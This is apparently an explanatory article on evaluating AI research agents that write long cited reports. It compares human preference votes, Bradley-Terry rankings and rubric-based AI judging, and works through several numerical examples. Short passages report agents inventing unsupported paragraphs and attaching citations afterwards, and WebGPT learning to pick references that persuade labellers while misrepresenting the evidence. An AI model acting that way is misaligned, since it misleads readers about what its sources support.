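# Human preference ratings and automated benchmarks for evaluating AI research agents that write long reports

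## What research agents produce and what an evaluation has to measure

An AI research agent is a language-model system that takes a question, plans an investigation, searches the web and reads pages over many steps, and writes a long report with citations. Companies usually sell this feature as "deep research". By October 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity all offered it, and TWiT.tv's podcast episode *Is AI Deep Research Worth the Wait?* put one complicated question to all four. Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent* lists due diligence and market analysis among the intended uses.

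*DeepResearchEval* (2026), a benchmark that collected reports from commercial systems during 2025, found that most systems' reports averaged more than ten thousand characters, and that those from a few systems, including OpenAI's, averaged several tens of thousands. To compare agents, evaluators have to judge reports of this length, often on subjects they only partly know, and researchers disagree about how to do this.

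### From question to report

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the agent to three actions: searching, fetching a page and stopping. A search returns titles, addresses and snippets, and a fetch returns the text of one page. The agent alternates between searching and fetching until it stops, and a language model then writes the report from the question and the collected pages. Commercial products add a good deal around this loop, but the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds that they are converging on it, with steps for planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing.

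Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one full run. A lead agent plans its approach and saves the plan to a separate memory, because the system truncates the agent's working text beyond 200,000 tokens (word fragments) and might cut the plan. The lead agent then starts several subagents, typically three to five, and gives each a piece of the question. The subagents search in parallel, assess the results and return their findings. If the findings seem insufficient, the lead agent starts more subagents; otherwise, it writes the report. A separate citation agent then looks through the source documents for passages that support each claim in the report.

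Other products differ in the details. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) gives a running time of 5 to 30 minutes and mentions hundreds of sources. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* has a setting that lets users revise the research plan before the run begins.

Anthropic's design adds citations after the prose is written, so a sentence could come from the model's training and be given a source later. Yu and colleagues use "synthesis hallucination" for a related failure, in which the model runs out of evidence and writes a paragraph from memory because the report's structure requires one. They list two more failures specific to report writing. When sources conflict, an agent may simply follow the one it read early, or it may drift from the user's question as it collects more pages. A reader who sees only the finished report would have trouble spotting any of these failures.

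Human preference ratings of cited answers were already a training signal in 2021, years before commercial research agents spread. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to browse through text commands such as search, click, scroll and quote, and to write a paragraph-length answer citing the passages it had quoted. The model learned to browse from about 6,000 human demonstrations. In about 21,500 comparisons, people then chose the better of two answers to the same question, each shown with its references. These choices trained a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted preference. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Commercial research agents spread from early 2025, with OpenAI's launch on February 2,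 and by June *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) was comparing four of them.

### Why there is no answer key

If asked whether a mid-sized city should replace its diesel buses with battery-electric ones, a transport economist might focus on purchase price, fuel and maintenance, while an engineer might focus on winter range, depot charging and the grid connection. Both reports could be accurate and useful without sharing a single sentence. In *DREAM*, an evaluation framework from Amazon Web Services, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that two experts will inevitably write distinct reports of potentially equal quality. Agents also vary from run to run. Anthropic notes that two runs from the same starting point can take different valid paths, one through three sources and the other through ten.

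Scoring a report by its resemblance to a model answer would therefore penalise good work. Some direct evidence comes from a related task, building tables that compare scientific papers. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) discusses ArxivDIGESTables, a benchmark that scores such tables partly on how many columns of a human-made table they recover. The systems also produced columns that the human table lacked, and these were not significantly less useful, but a pure matching score gives no credit for them. Nakano and colleagues had met the same problem. They relied on human comparisons partly because earlier work had found that ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was not a meaningful measure of long answers.

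The survey *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how evaluators can test systems that only look up facts by checking for an exact match with the known answer, but must assess full reports on factuality, verified citations, coherence and coverage of key points. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) treats report quality as a hidden function Q(r; q, E) of the report r, the question q and the evidence E available for that question. Quality has several dimensions, and their relevance depends on the question, so one fixed scorer will rarely suit every report. Every evaluation method therefore only approximates Q, and the debate is about which method distorts it least.

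### The parts of an evaluation

Each evaluation rests on a handful of choices, and two that look alike from outside can differ on any of them.

Benchmarks for research agents get their tasks from different sources. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Allen Institute for AI, tabulates twelve benchmarks. Six use tasks that experts wrote or selected, three use tasks from an AI model, two use real users' queries and one extracts its tasks from the abstracts of papers. The choice of systems to compare also matters. When Hwang and colleagues narrowed their comparison from six systems, several of them close in quality, to one strong, one middling and one weak system, agreement among judges rose substantially. High agreement may therefore partly reflect an easy comparison.

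A person or a language model then has to judge the reports on some scale. In the same study, experts read three reports on a question and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes. *DRBench Pro* (2026) has three experts rate each report from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality, and takes the mean. It also uses an AI judge (a language model that scores reports) to mark each report against a rubric, a list of criteria for the task. The judge can give one of three verdicts on each criterion, but the benchmark merges these into "satisfied" and "not satisfied" because the two-way version matched human-reviewed labels better for all three AI judges tested.

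The last step is to combine many judgements into one score. ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark that Hwang and colleagues examine, takes a plain average of four measures, so a report with excellent citations and thin coverage can score the same as one with poor citations and thorough coverage. Other benchmarks weight their criteria. When the judgements are votes between two answers, as on the public voting site Search Arena, a common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the votes into one strength score per system.

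A benchmark is often called "synthetic" when an AI model made it, but the term can apply separately to its tasks, criteria and judgements. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), for example, people wrote and reviewed the 2,593 criteria, but an AI judge applies them.

| Evaluation | Who made the tasks | Who made the criteria | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT comparisons (Nakano and colleagues) | People, mostly on Reddit | People | People |
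| *ResearchRubrics* | People | People | AI |
| DeepResearch Bench (Du and colleagues) | Experts | AI | AI |
| ScholarQA-CS2 (Hwang and colleagues) | Real users | AI | AI |
| *DeepResearchEval* | AI | AI | AI |

An objection to one column may not apply to the others. If AI-written criteria miss what experts care about, that is a problem for DeepResearch Bench but not for ResearchRubrics. Sources can also disagree about the labels. Hwang and colleagues list ResearcherBench's questions as synthetic, while *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric-based grading, describes the same questions as expert-curated.

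### Four qualities, and the gap between cited and true

Most evaluations measure some mix of four qualities. Ben Avraham and colleagues identified these qualities by extracting the detailed criteria from existing benchmarks and clustering them by meaning.

- **Presentation** covers clear sentences and sensible organisation, whatever the content.
- **Compliance with the task** means that the report answers the question, keeps to any stated limits and covers what a reader would expect. A bus report that never mentions charging fails here.
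- **Depth of analysis** concerns the reasoning: whether the report explains causes and weighs evidence or only stacks up findings.
- **Quality of sources** concerns the evidence behind the claims.

*DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports, uses a finer grouping of seven dimensions and 25 subdimensions, based on 80 professional standards from 20 fields. The coarser list is enough to compare most benchmarks, though its fourth item doesn't make a distinction that will be important later.

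Suppose, using invented prices, that the bus report says a new electric bus costs $700,000 and cites a transit agency's page from several years ago. The page gives that figure, but the price has since risen to $900,000. The claim has citation support because the cited page backs it, but it lacks factual correctness because it is false today. If the report instead gives the correct $900,000 but cites a page about bus routes that mentions no prices, the claim is factually correct but lacks citation support. A checker who opens only the cited pages will accept the outdated price and reject the current one.

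Nakano and colleagues asked labellers to judge whether a reliable reference or common knowledge backed each claim. They did not ask labellers to research whether the claim was true, because that would have been difficult and subjective. This made the verdicts less noisy, but they acknowledged that it also rewarded a model for picking references that would convince a labeller, even when those references gave an unfair picture of the evidence.

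Even citation support has more than one definition. Zhang and colleagues point out that "citation recall" in AutoSurvey, a system that writes literature surveys, covers only sentences that already carry a citation. Elsewhere, it is the share of all claims in the report that the cited sources support. If a report makes 40 claims and cites sources for only ten, and those sources support all ten, it scores 100% by AutoSurvey's definition and 25% by the other.

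### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually test an evaluation method by comparing its verdicts with people's, which is called meta-evaluation. They also compare people's verdicts with each other to see how much agreement they can reasonably expect. A small example illustrates three common statistics for these comparisons. Two judges, Ana and Tom, read four reports on the bus question. Each judge ranks the reports and marks each one usable or unusable. Either judge could be a person or an AI model.

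| Report | Ana's rank | Ana's verdict | Tom's rank | Tom's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | usable | 1 | usable |
| B | 2 | usable | 3 | unusable |
| C | 3 | usable | 2 | usable |
| D | 4 | unusable | 4 | unusable |

*Percentage agreement* is the share of reports on which the verdicts match. Ana and Tom differ only on B, so they agree on three of the four reports, or 75%.

Some of that would happen by luck. Ana calls three quarters of the reports usable and Tom calls half of them usable. If they handed out verdicts at random at those rates, both would say "usable" 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% of the time and both would say "unusable" 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time, which makes 50% agreement by chance. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance the judges cover:

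κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If Tom had passed all four reports, he and Ana would still agree on three of four, but chance agreement would also be 75%, so kappa would fall to 0. A raw agreement percentage can therefore make a lenient judge look more reliable than he is. In *Autorubric*, two AI judges marked research reports criterion by criterion and agreed 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53, which implies chance agreement of about 54%.

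*Kendall's tau* measures how closely two rankings agree. Ana and Tom each ranked four reports, which form six pairs. They put five of the pairs in the same order and disagree on one, B against C, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. A variant, tau-b, adjusts for ties.

Agreement figures depend on how ties are counted. Hwang and colleagues report that their experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs when cases where one expert chose a tie and the other chose a winner counted as disagreement. With half credit for such cases, the figure for the same judgements was 82.9%. Nakano and colleagues also gave half credit and reported 73% agreement between labellers, so their figure is not comparable with the 55.0%.

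The same formulas can measure agreement at two levels. Report-level agreement compares verdicts on individual reports, such as Ana's and Tom's. System-level agreement averages each system's scores over many questions and then compares the rankings of the systems, which lets many individual errors cancel out. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, the tau-b between benchmark and experts was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for single reports, so a method that is tolerable for ranking systems can still be a poor guide to any one report.

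### Four positions

Supporters of human preference ratings hold that reports exist to serve readers, so the most direct test is to show readers two reports and ask which is better. Those who favour written criteria think a vote gives too little information about why readers preferred a report. They would rather have an AI judge mark each report against a rubric, which is cheap to repeat and shows where the report fell short. A third group gives agents short questions with known answers instead of judging prose, as in BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find information. Those who favour checking claims object that a report can contain false statements even if it pleases a reader, satisfies a rubric and comes from an agent that searches well, so they check its statements one at a time.

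In practice, developers combine human and automated evaluation. Anthropic had an AI judge grade hundreds of outputs against a rubric that included source quality, and it also used human testers. The human testers noticed that early versions of the agent kept choosing content farms, sites built to rank high in search results, over more authoritative academic PDFs and personal blogs that ranked lower.

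## The case for human preference ratings

Supporters of human preference ratings argue that the person who asked for a research report is the best judge of it, because they wanted it to help them decide or understand something. In *Search Arena & What We’re Learning About Human Preference*, King, Miroyan and Wu contrast two kinds of question. "Who invented the lightbulb?" has a known answer, so a program can mark the reply. A request for a product comparison or a recommendation has no single right answer, and they argue that "only real people can judge what's actually helpful" in such cases. They accept that accuracy matters but don't think it is enough.

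### Why the asker, and why a comparison

Suppose a councillor and a depot manager both ask whether their city should replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The councillor has to vote next week and wants the main costs on two pages. The depot manager wants to know how many buses can charge overnight. Neither writes this in the question, so an outside expert may well pick the longer, more thorough report for both, which would be the wrong choice for the councillor. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the person who wrote the question vote on the answers, because "only the original user knows the hidden intent behind their prompt". In *DSArena* (2026), which evaluates data-analysis agents, users also supply their own data files, then judge two complete analyses against their own goals and data.

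Supporters also think comparing two reports is easier than scoring one on a scale. If Ana scores every report two points higher than Tom does, their scores never match, even if they prefer the same report in every pair. Comparison removes this difference between lenient and strict judges. It also shows the judge some of what a report could have included. For example, a reader may not notice that a report on electric buses omits battery replacement until a second report covers it.

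Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *CompareDR*, but with an AI judge instead of a person. They made 120 revisions of 40 research reports, a third of them better than the original, a third worse and a third equivalent, and had people confirm the direction of each change. One version of their evaluator followed guidelines to compare reports side by side on qualities such as reasoning and readability. The other used the same guidelines to give each report separate marks from 1 to 5. The side-by-side version recognised 32 of the 40 improvements, and the version with separate marks recognised six. The gap was narrower for the worse revisions (19 against 14), and separate marks did slightly better at recognising equivalent ones. The researchers chose each method's threshold for a tie on these same reports, which probably inflates the figures, but six out of 40 is still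 a poor result for separate marks. People may not behave like the model, however.

Wu and colleagues point out that the preferred report in a pair may still fail to do what the user asked, so they also check each report separately against the requirements of the task. Voting sites address this problem more crudely, with a button for "both are bad".

### How Search Arena works

Search Arena opened in March 2025 as a tab on Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public compare AI models. A user types a question, and two models with web search answer it side by side. The site hides the models' names and randomises which answer appears on the left. Each company formats citations in its own way, which could reveal which model wrote an answer, so the site shows some answers in a standard format. The user can open the citations, ask follow-up questions and vote at any time that A is better,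 B is better, the two are tied or both are bad.

In seven weeks, Miroyan and colleagues collected 24,069 conversations with 11,650 users from 136 countries, along with 12,652 votes. The 13 models came from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI.

The researchers sorted the questions by what the user wanted, and only 19.3% were factual lookups. The rest asked for things like analysis, recommendations, explanations or a synthesis of several sources. GPT-4.1 did the labelling, after the researchers had checked it against human labels (Cohen's kappa was 0.81 when either of the top two labels could match). A test made only of short questions with known answers therefore leaves out about four fifths of what these users wanted. The users aren't a random sample of the public, but they knew they were using a search tool, which should have made lookups more common, if anything. People who wait half an hour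 for a research agent presumably ask for even fewer lookups.

To check whether users were voting at random, Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The votes clearly contain some signal, but the other 32% is hard to interpret. Some of the disagreement may come from users who knew what they wanted when the experts did not, and some from users who voted carelessly. An outsider can't easily separate the two, especially since hidden intent is a plausible explanation for any disagreement.

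Another experiment suggests more clearly that voters respond to content. The researchers entered two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with web search and one without, in the general-purpose Text Arena. They hid the search version's inline citations, so voters couldn't reward the look of them. Over 544 comparisons the two versions were about even, with 143 votes for the search version, 156 for the other and 245 ties. On factual lookups, however, voters favoured the search version (p = 0.012).

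The main weakness of Search Arena as evidence about research agents is that its answers are short. Replies to factual lookups averaged 168 words and replies to requests for analysis averaged 393, while typical research reports are several times as long. A user can read two 400-word answers in a few minutes, but may behave quite differently with two long reports. *DR-Arena* (Gao, 2026) still uses the Search Arena ranking as the measure of human preference against which it compares its automated evaluation of six research agents.

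### From votes to scores

A pile of votes isn't yet a ranking, especially when some pairs of systems have met more often than others. The Bradley-Terry model gives each system a strength, s, and assumes that the strengths of two systems determine how often voters prefer one to the other:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If A has twice the strength of B, voters should choose A two times out of three. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. With those strengths, each system's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

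Suppose systems A, B and C meet in pairs, with 30 votes per pair and no ties. Voters prefer A to B by 22 to 8, B to C by 22 to 8, and A to C also by 22 to 8. That gives A 44 wins, B 30 and C 16. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce these totals:

- A: 30 × 4/6 + 30 × 4/5 = 20 + 24 = 44
- B: 30 × 2/6 + 30 × 2/3 = 10 + 20 = 30
- C: 30 × 1/5 + 30 × 1/3 = 6 + 10 = 16

| Pair | Actual votes | Votes the model predicts |
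|---|---|---|
| A against B | 22–8 | 20–10 |
| B against C | 22–8 | 20–10 |
| A against C | 22–8 | 24–6 |

The model matches the totals but not the results for individual pairs. A beat B at odds of almost three to one, and B beat C at the same odds, so on a single scale of strength A should beat C at odds of more than seven to one. A's actual odds in the votes were much lower. This could happen if C was good at something A lacked, but the model can't represent such a pattern, so its fitted strengths are a compromise.

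Only the ratios between strengths matter, and leaderboards usually convert them to a scale borrowed from chess, on which a tenfold difference in strength is worth 400 points:

rating = 1000 + 400 × log₁₀(s / s_C)

This puts C at 1000, B at about 1120 and A at about 1241. Doubling the strength always adds about 120 points.

The same conversion makes real leaderboards easier to read. On March 26, 2026, the Search Arena ranking by Arena (2026), the company that runs these voting sites, was based on 335,858 votes for 23 models. The first model had 1254 points and the second 1219. On the usual scale, this 35-point gap means that voters would choose the first model over the second about 55% of the time. The models in second to eighth place were within 12 points of each other. Although each had thousands of votes, the ranking showed that each could possibly belong anywhere from second to eighth.

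The model is popular partly because it is easy to extend. In log-odds, the formula becomes a plain subtraction, to which a researcher can add terms for anything else that might sway a vote:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = r_A − r_B + b

Here r is the logarithm of a system's strength, and b could stand for the advantage of appearing on the left. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a correction of this kind in May, after the company found that some of its newer votes favoured the model on the left. Miroyan and colleagues used the same method to show that longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win. Wu and colleagues use a related statistical model that keeps ties and distinguishes slight preferences from clear ones.

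In July 2026 Arena acknowledged that votes may miss factual errors, since checking claims by hand is slow, and added an optional ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checks. For a sample of comparisons, AI search agents estimate the probability that each checkable claim is true, and the answer with the higher average wins a separate factual contest. Arena then fits a single score for each model to both kinds of result, giving the factual results a default weight of 25%. A model that declines to make any claims can't lose the factual contest, so votes are needed to penalise answers that are too cautious to be useful.

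In all these versions, the score describes a system across many questions, not a single report. Hwang and colleagues find that preference rankings are best suited to this use.

### Votes on whole research reports

*Deep Research Comparator* (2025), from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon, applies the arena design to full research reports. An annotator submits a question, and the platform passes it to two anonymous agents chosen at random. The platform shows the agents' intermediate steps as they work, then their reports, and the annotator votes for the better one. Annotators can also give a thumbs up or down to individual steps, or highlight and rate passages in a report. These detailed ratings address a common complaint that developers can't tell from votes what to fix.

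In a trial, 17 students and industry researchers compared three agents on 176 questions. They also rated 1,281 steps and 593 passages.

| Agent | Bradley-Terry score | Approval of steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | 1135 | 74.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 1087 | 90.7% |
| Simple DeepResearch (the researchers' own baseline) | 1000 | 90.3% |

GPT Researcher had the best reports but the worst-rated steps. The researchers think this is because it runs several agents in parallel and displays loosely ordered, often minimal messages about what they are doing, whereas the researchers' own baseline shows its full reasoning and actions. If so, annotators were rating how well each agent described its work, which may have little to do with how well it searched. This would need to be fixed before training an agent on step ratings.

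The trial is too small to settle the order at the top. A gap of 48 points corresponds to a win rate of about 57%. If the 176 votes were spread evenly over three pairs, each pair would have about 59 votes and a margin of error of around 13 percentage points. The researchers also gave all annotators the same four questions to see whether they agreed. They mostly agreed when comparing GPT Researcher with Perplexity, with between 75% and 100% choosing GPT Researcher. When comparing GPT Researcher with the baseline, they split evenly on three questions and 60 to 40 on the fourth, although these two agents were the furthest apart in the overall ranking. The trial had no "tie" button, so annotators who saw no difference still had to pick a side.

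Arena has not turned this design into a live ranking of research agents. Search Arena is still active, and Arena added eight models to it on October 13, 2026, but it ranks models with web search and not long reports as such. For agents, the company went another way. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, has no pairwise votes at all. Arena assigns a model at random to each user's session, records what happens and compares the averages across models. At launch it counted five signals:

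- whether the user clicked approve or disapprove on a task
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it
- how quickly the agent recovered from command-line errors
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist

The first three still depend on the person who set the task, so the argument about hidden intent still applies, even though the method drops the comparison. These signals also have problems. Until Arena changed it in September, the measure of corrections gave a model more chances to score if it made more mistakes.

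Research is a substantial part of what people do there. In one week, Arena counted 160,480 tasks, of which about 17,000 (10.8%) were research and lookup. But in August, Arena divided the ranking into Code, Chat and Work. Professional research falls under Work, together with planning and document creation, and everyday research falls under Chat, so users can't tell from any of the three categories which agent writes the best research reports.

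Research on another kind of agent offers some support for collecting votes. *Computer Agent Arena* gathered 2,201 votes on 12 agents that operate a computer, and argues that static benchmarks diverge substantially from evaluation by users with real tasks. Operating a computer is a different job from writing reports, but the complaint about fixed test sets is the same in both cases.

### Preference claims in product launches

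Companies also run private comparisons and publish the results. In 2025, Google's *Deep Research is now available on Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental* stated that raters preferred its reports to those of other leading providers by more than 2 to 1. Li's *Deep Research powered by Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) now available* gives the overall result against OpenAI's agent as 69.9% to 30.1% in Google's favor. The questions covered professional uses, such as academic and industry research, and personal ones, such as travel and shopping.

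Neither account gives the number of raters or questions, but the sample needn't have been large, since about 25 independent comparisons would be enough to distinguish a 70% win rate from a coin flip. The larger problem is that nobody outside Google can tell who the raters were, whether they had written the questions, how Google chose the questions, or whether the raters read the reports to the end. If Google's staff picked the kind of questions they had been developing the product for, a 2-to-1 result could be genuine and still not hold for other users.

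Google disclosed the four criteria besides overall preference: following instructions, comprehensiveness, completeness and writing quality. The definitions Li gives don't cover whether the claims are true or the citations support them. A long, well-organised report with several invented figures could score well on all four.

*Build with Gemini Deep Research*, Google's announcement of a later version of its research agent, instead cites state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and DeepSearchQA. Outsiders can at least look up what those tests contain.

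### The price of a reliable comparison

Votes from people who read carefully are expensive, mainly because the differences between good systems are small. Suppose readers really prefer system A to system B 55% of the time, about the gap between first and second place on Search Arena in March 2026. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, needs this many independent comparisons:

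n = (1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because the gap is squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

The cost depends on how long each comparison takes. Assume that an expert needs 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports and earns $31 an hour. One ranking of three reports contains three pairs, so the most generous reading is 15 minutes per comparison, which gives these costs:

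| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 1,225 | $38,000 |
| 55% | 780 | 195 | $6,000 |
| 60% | 190 | 48 | $1,500 |
| 70% | 47 | 12 | $360 |

On these assumptions, establishing a 55% win rate for one pair of systems costs at least $6,000, and probably more. Someone who compares only two reports still has to read both, which would take about 30 minutes at the same pace and raise the cost to $12,000. The formula also assumes independent comparisons. If ten people judge the same two reports, or one person judges 50 pairs, their votes are likely to be correlated, so the evaluator needs more of them. An agent still being developed changes often, so the team would have to pay again after each important change.

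Defenders of preference ratings can fairly reply that almost nobody needs to pay for votes. People already using a product will vote for free, and they bring their own questions. By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected more than 82 million votes. Search Arena had 247,944 votes in Arena's ranking for February 25, 2026, and nearly 88,000 more a month later. At that rate it collects 780 votes in about six hours, although they are spread over many pairs of models. Votes can also come from people who didn't set out to compare models. From March 2026, Arena turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models, and it found the bias towards the left-hand side in the votes from these chats.

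Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people prefer them. Defenders of human ratings can cite this finding against replacing the voters with an AI judge, which would be cheaper still.

Free votes are seriously limited when the reports are long, because nobody knows how much the voters have read. A user who wanted a quick answer might pick a report after looking only at the opening summaries and headings. Even paid annotators do this. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes choosing a report after skimming the first few paragraphs as a common failure. Its guidelines therefore have each of its 16 annotators first write down what the question calls for, then read each report in full without comparing them, then reread them side by side on four dimensions, and only then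 choose and write down the main reason.

A voting site could hardly demand this of its visitors. Its votes are easy to collect largely because each takes only seconds, and a voter who stops at the third paragraph of a report can't account for an error in the twentieth.

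## The case for scoring reports against written criteria

Rubrics appeal to developers mainly because they show what to fix. In *DeepResearch Bench II*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge mark the reports of OpenAI's research agent against rubrics. The reports met 89% of the criteria for presentation but only 40% of those for finding the relevant information.

The same tasks and criteria can also be reused for every new agent, so nobody has to recruit voters again. In *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) compared 17 systems on 100 tasks and had two AI judges mark the roughly 1,700 reports. Experts in the study by Hwang and colleagues took about 15 minutes a report, and at that pace one person would have needed more than 400 hours. Du and colleagues put the cost of their AI judge at $0.13 per task, or $13 for all 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench. The earlier estimate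 for detecting a 55% preference among readers was $6,000 or more, though the two methods provide different kinds of evidence.

Wang and colleagues had AI judges give each report an overall mark from 0 to 10, and even the best judge models agreed with people less than 60% of the time. The judges tended to form a favourable impression, justify it with remarks such as "the report is overall well written", and miss errors further down. Narrow questions instead make the judge look for particular things.

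### How RACE scores a report

DeepResearch Bench has 100 tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. To decide how many tasks each field should get, Du and colleagues took 96,147 queries people had put to a chatbot with web search and kept the 44,019 that called for real research. People with doctorates or at least five years' experience in each field then wrote the tasks.

The benchmark's method for scoring reports is called RACE. It has five steps:

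1. An AI judge reads the task and proposes weights for four fixed dimensions: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times, and RACE averages the proposals.
2. Within each dimension, the judge writes criteria for this particular task and gives them weights that add up to 1.
3. The judge reads the new report (the target) together with a reference report on the same task, and marks both on every criterion.
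4. RACE combines the marks into one for each dimension, then into one overall mark for each report.
5. It divides the target's mark by the sum of the two marks.

For the question about replacing diesel buses, the judge might give depth the most weight, because the city needs a reasoned recommendation. With invented marks out of ten, the calculation could look like this:

| Dimension | Weight | Target | Reference |
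|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Depth | 0.4 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Instruction-following | 0.2 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Readability | 0.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Weighted total | | 7.2 | 8.0 |

score = 7.2 / (7.2 + 8.0) = 0.474

The leaderboard would show this as 47.4. RACE uses the reference report because, in early experiments, the judge gave nearly every report a high score when it scored them one at a time. The program also removes citation formatting before judging, since long citations interfered with the scoring. A separate procedure, FACT, checks the citations.

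### Why the scores bunch near 50

A report as good as the reference scores exactly 50, and the formula compresses everything around that point. If the reference has a mark of 8, the possible scores are:

| Target's mark | RACE score |
|---|---|
| 4.0 | 33.3 |
| 6.0 | 42.9 |
| 7.2 | 47.4 |
| 8.0 | 50.0 |
| 9.0 | 52.9 |
| 10.0 | 55.6 |

Near the middle, a 10% difference in marks moves the score by only about 2.5 points, and even a perfect report can't score above 55.6 against this reference.

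The formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, but the result isn't a win rate. An agent whose marks were 10% below the reference on every task would lose all 100 comparisons and still score 47.4.

Dividing a score by 100 minus that score undoes the compression. In the first results, from 2025, Gemini's agent scored 48.88, OpenAI's 46.98, Perplexity's 42.25 and Grok's 40.24. By this calculation, OpenAI's reports earned roughly 89% of the reference reports' marks and Grok's roughly 67%, so the gap of less than seven points between their scores was large. Du and colleagues advise readers to look at the proportional differences between scores, but even these understate the gap. A score of 45 is 90% of 50, the score for matching the reference, but it corresponds to only 82% of the reference's marks.

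### One model in several roles

In that first version, Gemini 2.5 Pro set the weights, wrote the criteria and scored the reports. Google's research agent, built on the same model, wrote the reference reports and then ranked first among the four research agents.

*ResearchRubrics* raises a concern about circularity in benchmarks built this way. A judge may favour reports that resemble its own writing. The criteria, reference report and judge can also all miss the same topic. If Gemini misses the cost of retraining drivers and mechanics, its criteria won't mention retraining and its reference report will probably leave it out, so the judge won't penalise a report for omitting retraining or give credit to one that covers it.

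In May 2026, Du and colleagues replaced the judge with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and marked the original reports again, which gives some evidence on favouritism. If each company's model favoured its own agent, OpenAI's agent should have gained on Google's. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), which presents a research agent from the Chinese company Meituan, reproduces the official results as of September 14, when Google's agent had 49.98 and OpenAI's had 47.84. The gap had grown slightly, so favouritism by the judge probably doesn't explain the original order.

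Changing the judge can't settle whether there are blind spots, because the reference reports are still those Google's agent wrote in April 2025. RACE matched experts' preferences between reports about as often as other experts did, but experts who read only those reports may overlook the same omission.

### Criteria written by people

The obvious reply to the circularity objection is to have people write the criteria. *ResearchRubrics*, from the data company Scale AI, did this for 101 tasks. One person wrote each question and its criteria, a second reviewed them and a third made a final check, with no AI drafts at any stage. The work took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per task. The people *ResearchRubrics* calls experts had a strong background in science or engineering and worked in areas they knew, but they were not necessarily specialists in the subject of each question.

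Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5. Weights of +4 and +5 mark things without which a report is fundamentally flawed, and small positive weights mark welcome extras. Negative weights describe mistakes, so a report loses points when it "satisfies" them. The judge's verdict counts as 1 for satisfied, 0.5 for partially satisfied and 0 for not satisfied. An invented rubric for the bus question shows how this works:

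| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares lifetime costs of diesel and electric buses | +5 | Satisfied | 5 |
| Explains how cold weather affects range | +4 | Partially | 2 |
| Covers charging equipment at the depot | +3 | Satisfied | 3 |
| Discusses what happens to old batteries | +2 | Not satisfied | 0 |
| Presents an outdated price as current | −4 | Satisfied | −4 |
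| Digresses into private cars | −2 | Not satisfied | 0 |

score = (5 + 2 + 3 − 4) / (5 + 4 + 3 + 2) = 6 / 14 = 0.43

The divisor includes only the positive weights, so a report with every merit and no mistakes scores 1. The outdated price alone lowers this report's score by 0.29. If the judge could only answer yes or no, the report would also lose its partial credit for cold weather, and its score would drop to 4/14, or 0.29. Real scores also fell without partial credit. Google's agent, which led under both scoring methods, dropped from 67.7% to 61.5%.

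Two reports can both score 60%, one because it lacks something essential and the other because it lacks several extras. The weights let a developer tell the two cases apart. The rubrics also showed that the three agents tested seldom failed to meet a question's explicit requirements. Between 45% and 50% of failures involved either requirements that a knowledgeable reader would take for granted or connecting information from several sources.

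Even when people write the rubric, an AI still judges the reports, so the evaluation remains partly circular. A rubric written by people can also still reward length. For the agents from Google and OpenAI, the correlation between a report's length and its score was about 0.24 to 0.28. That correlation may be partly fair, since a longer report can cover more of what the question needs, but a longer report also has more chances to satisfy a criterion with a passing mention.

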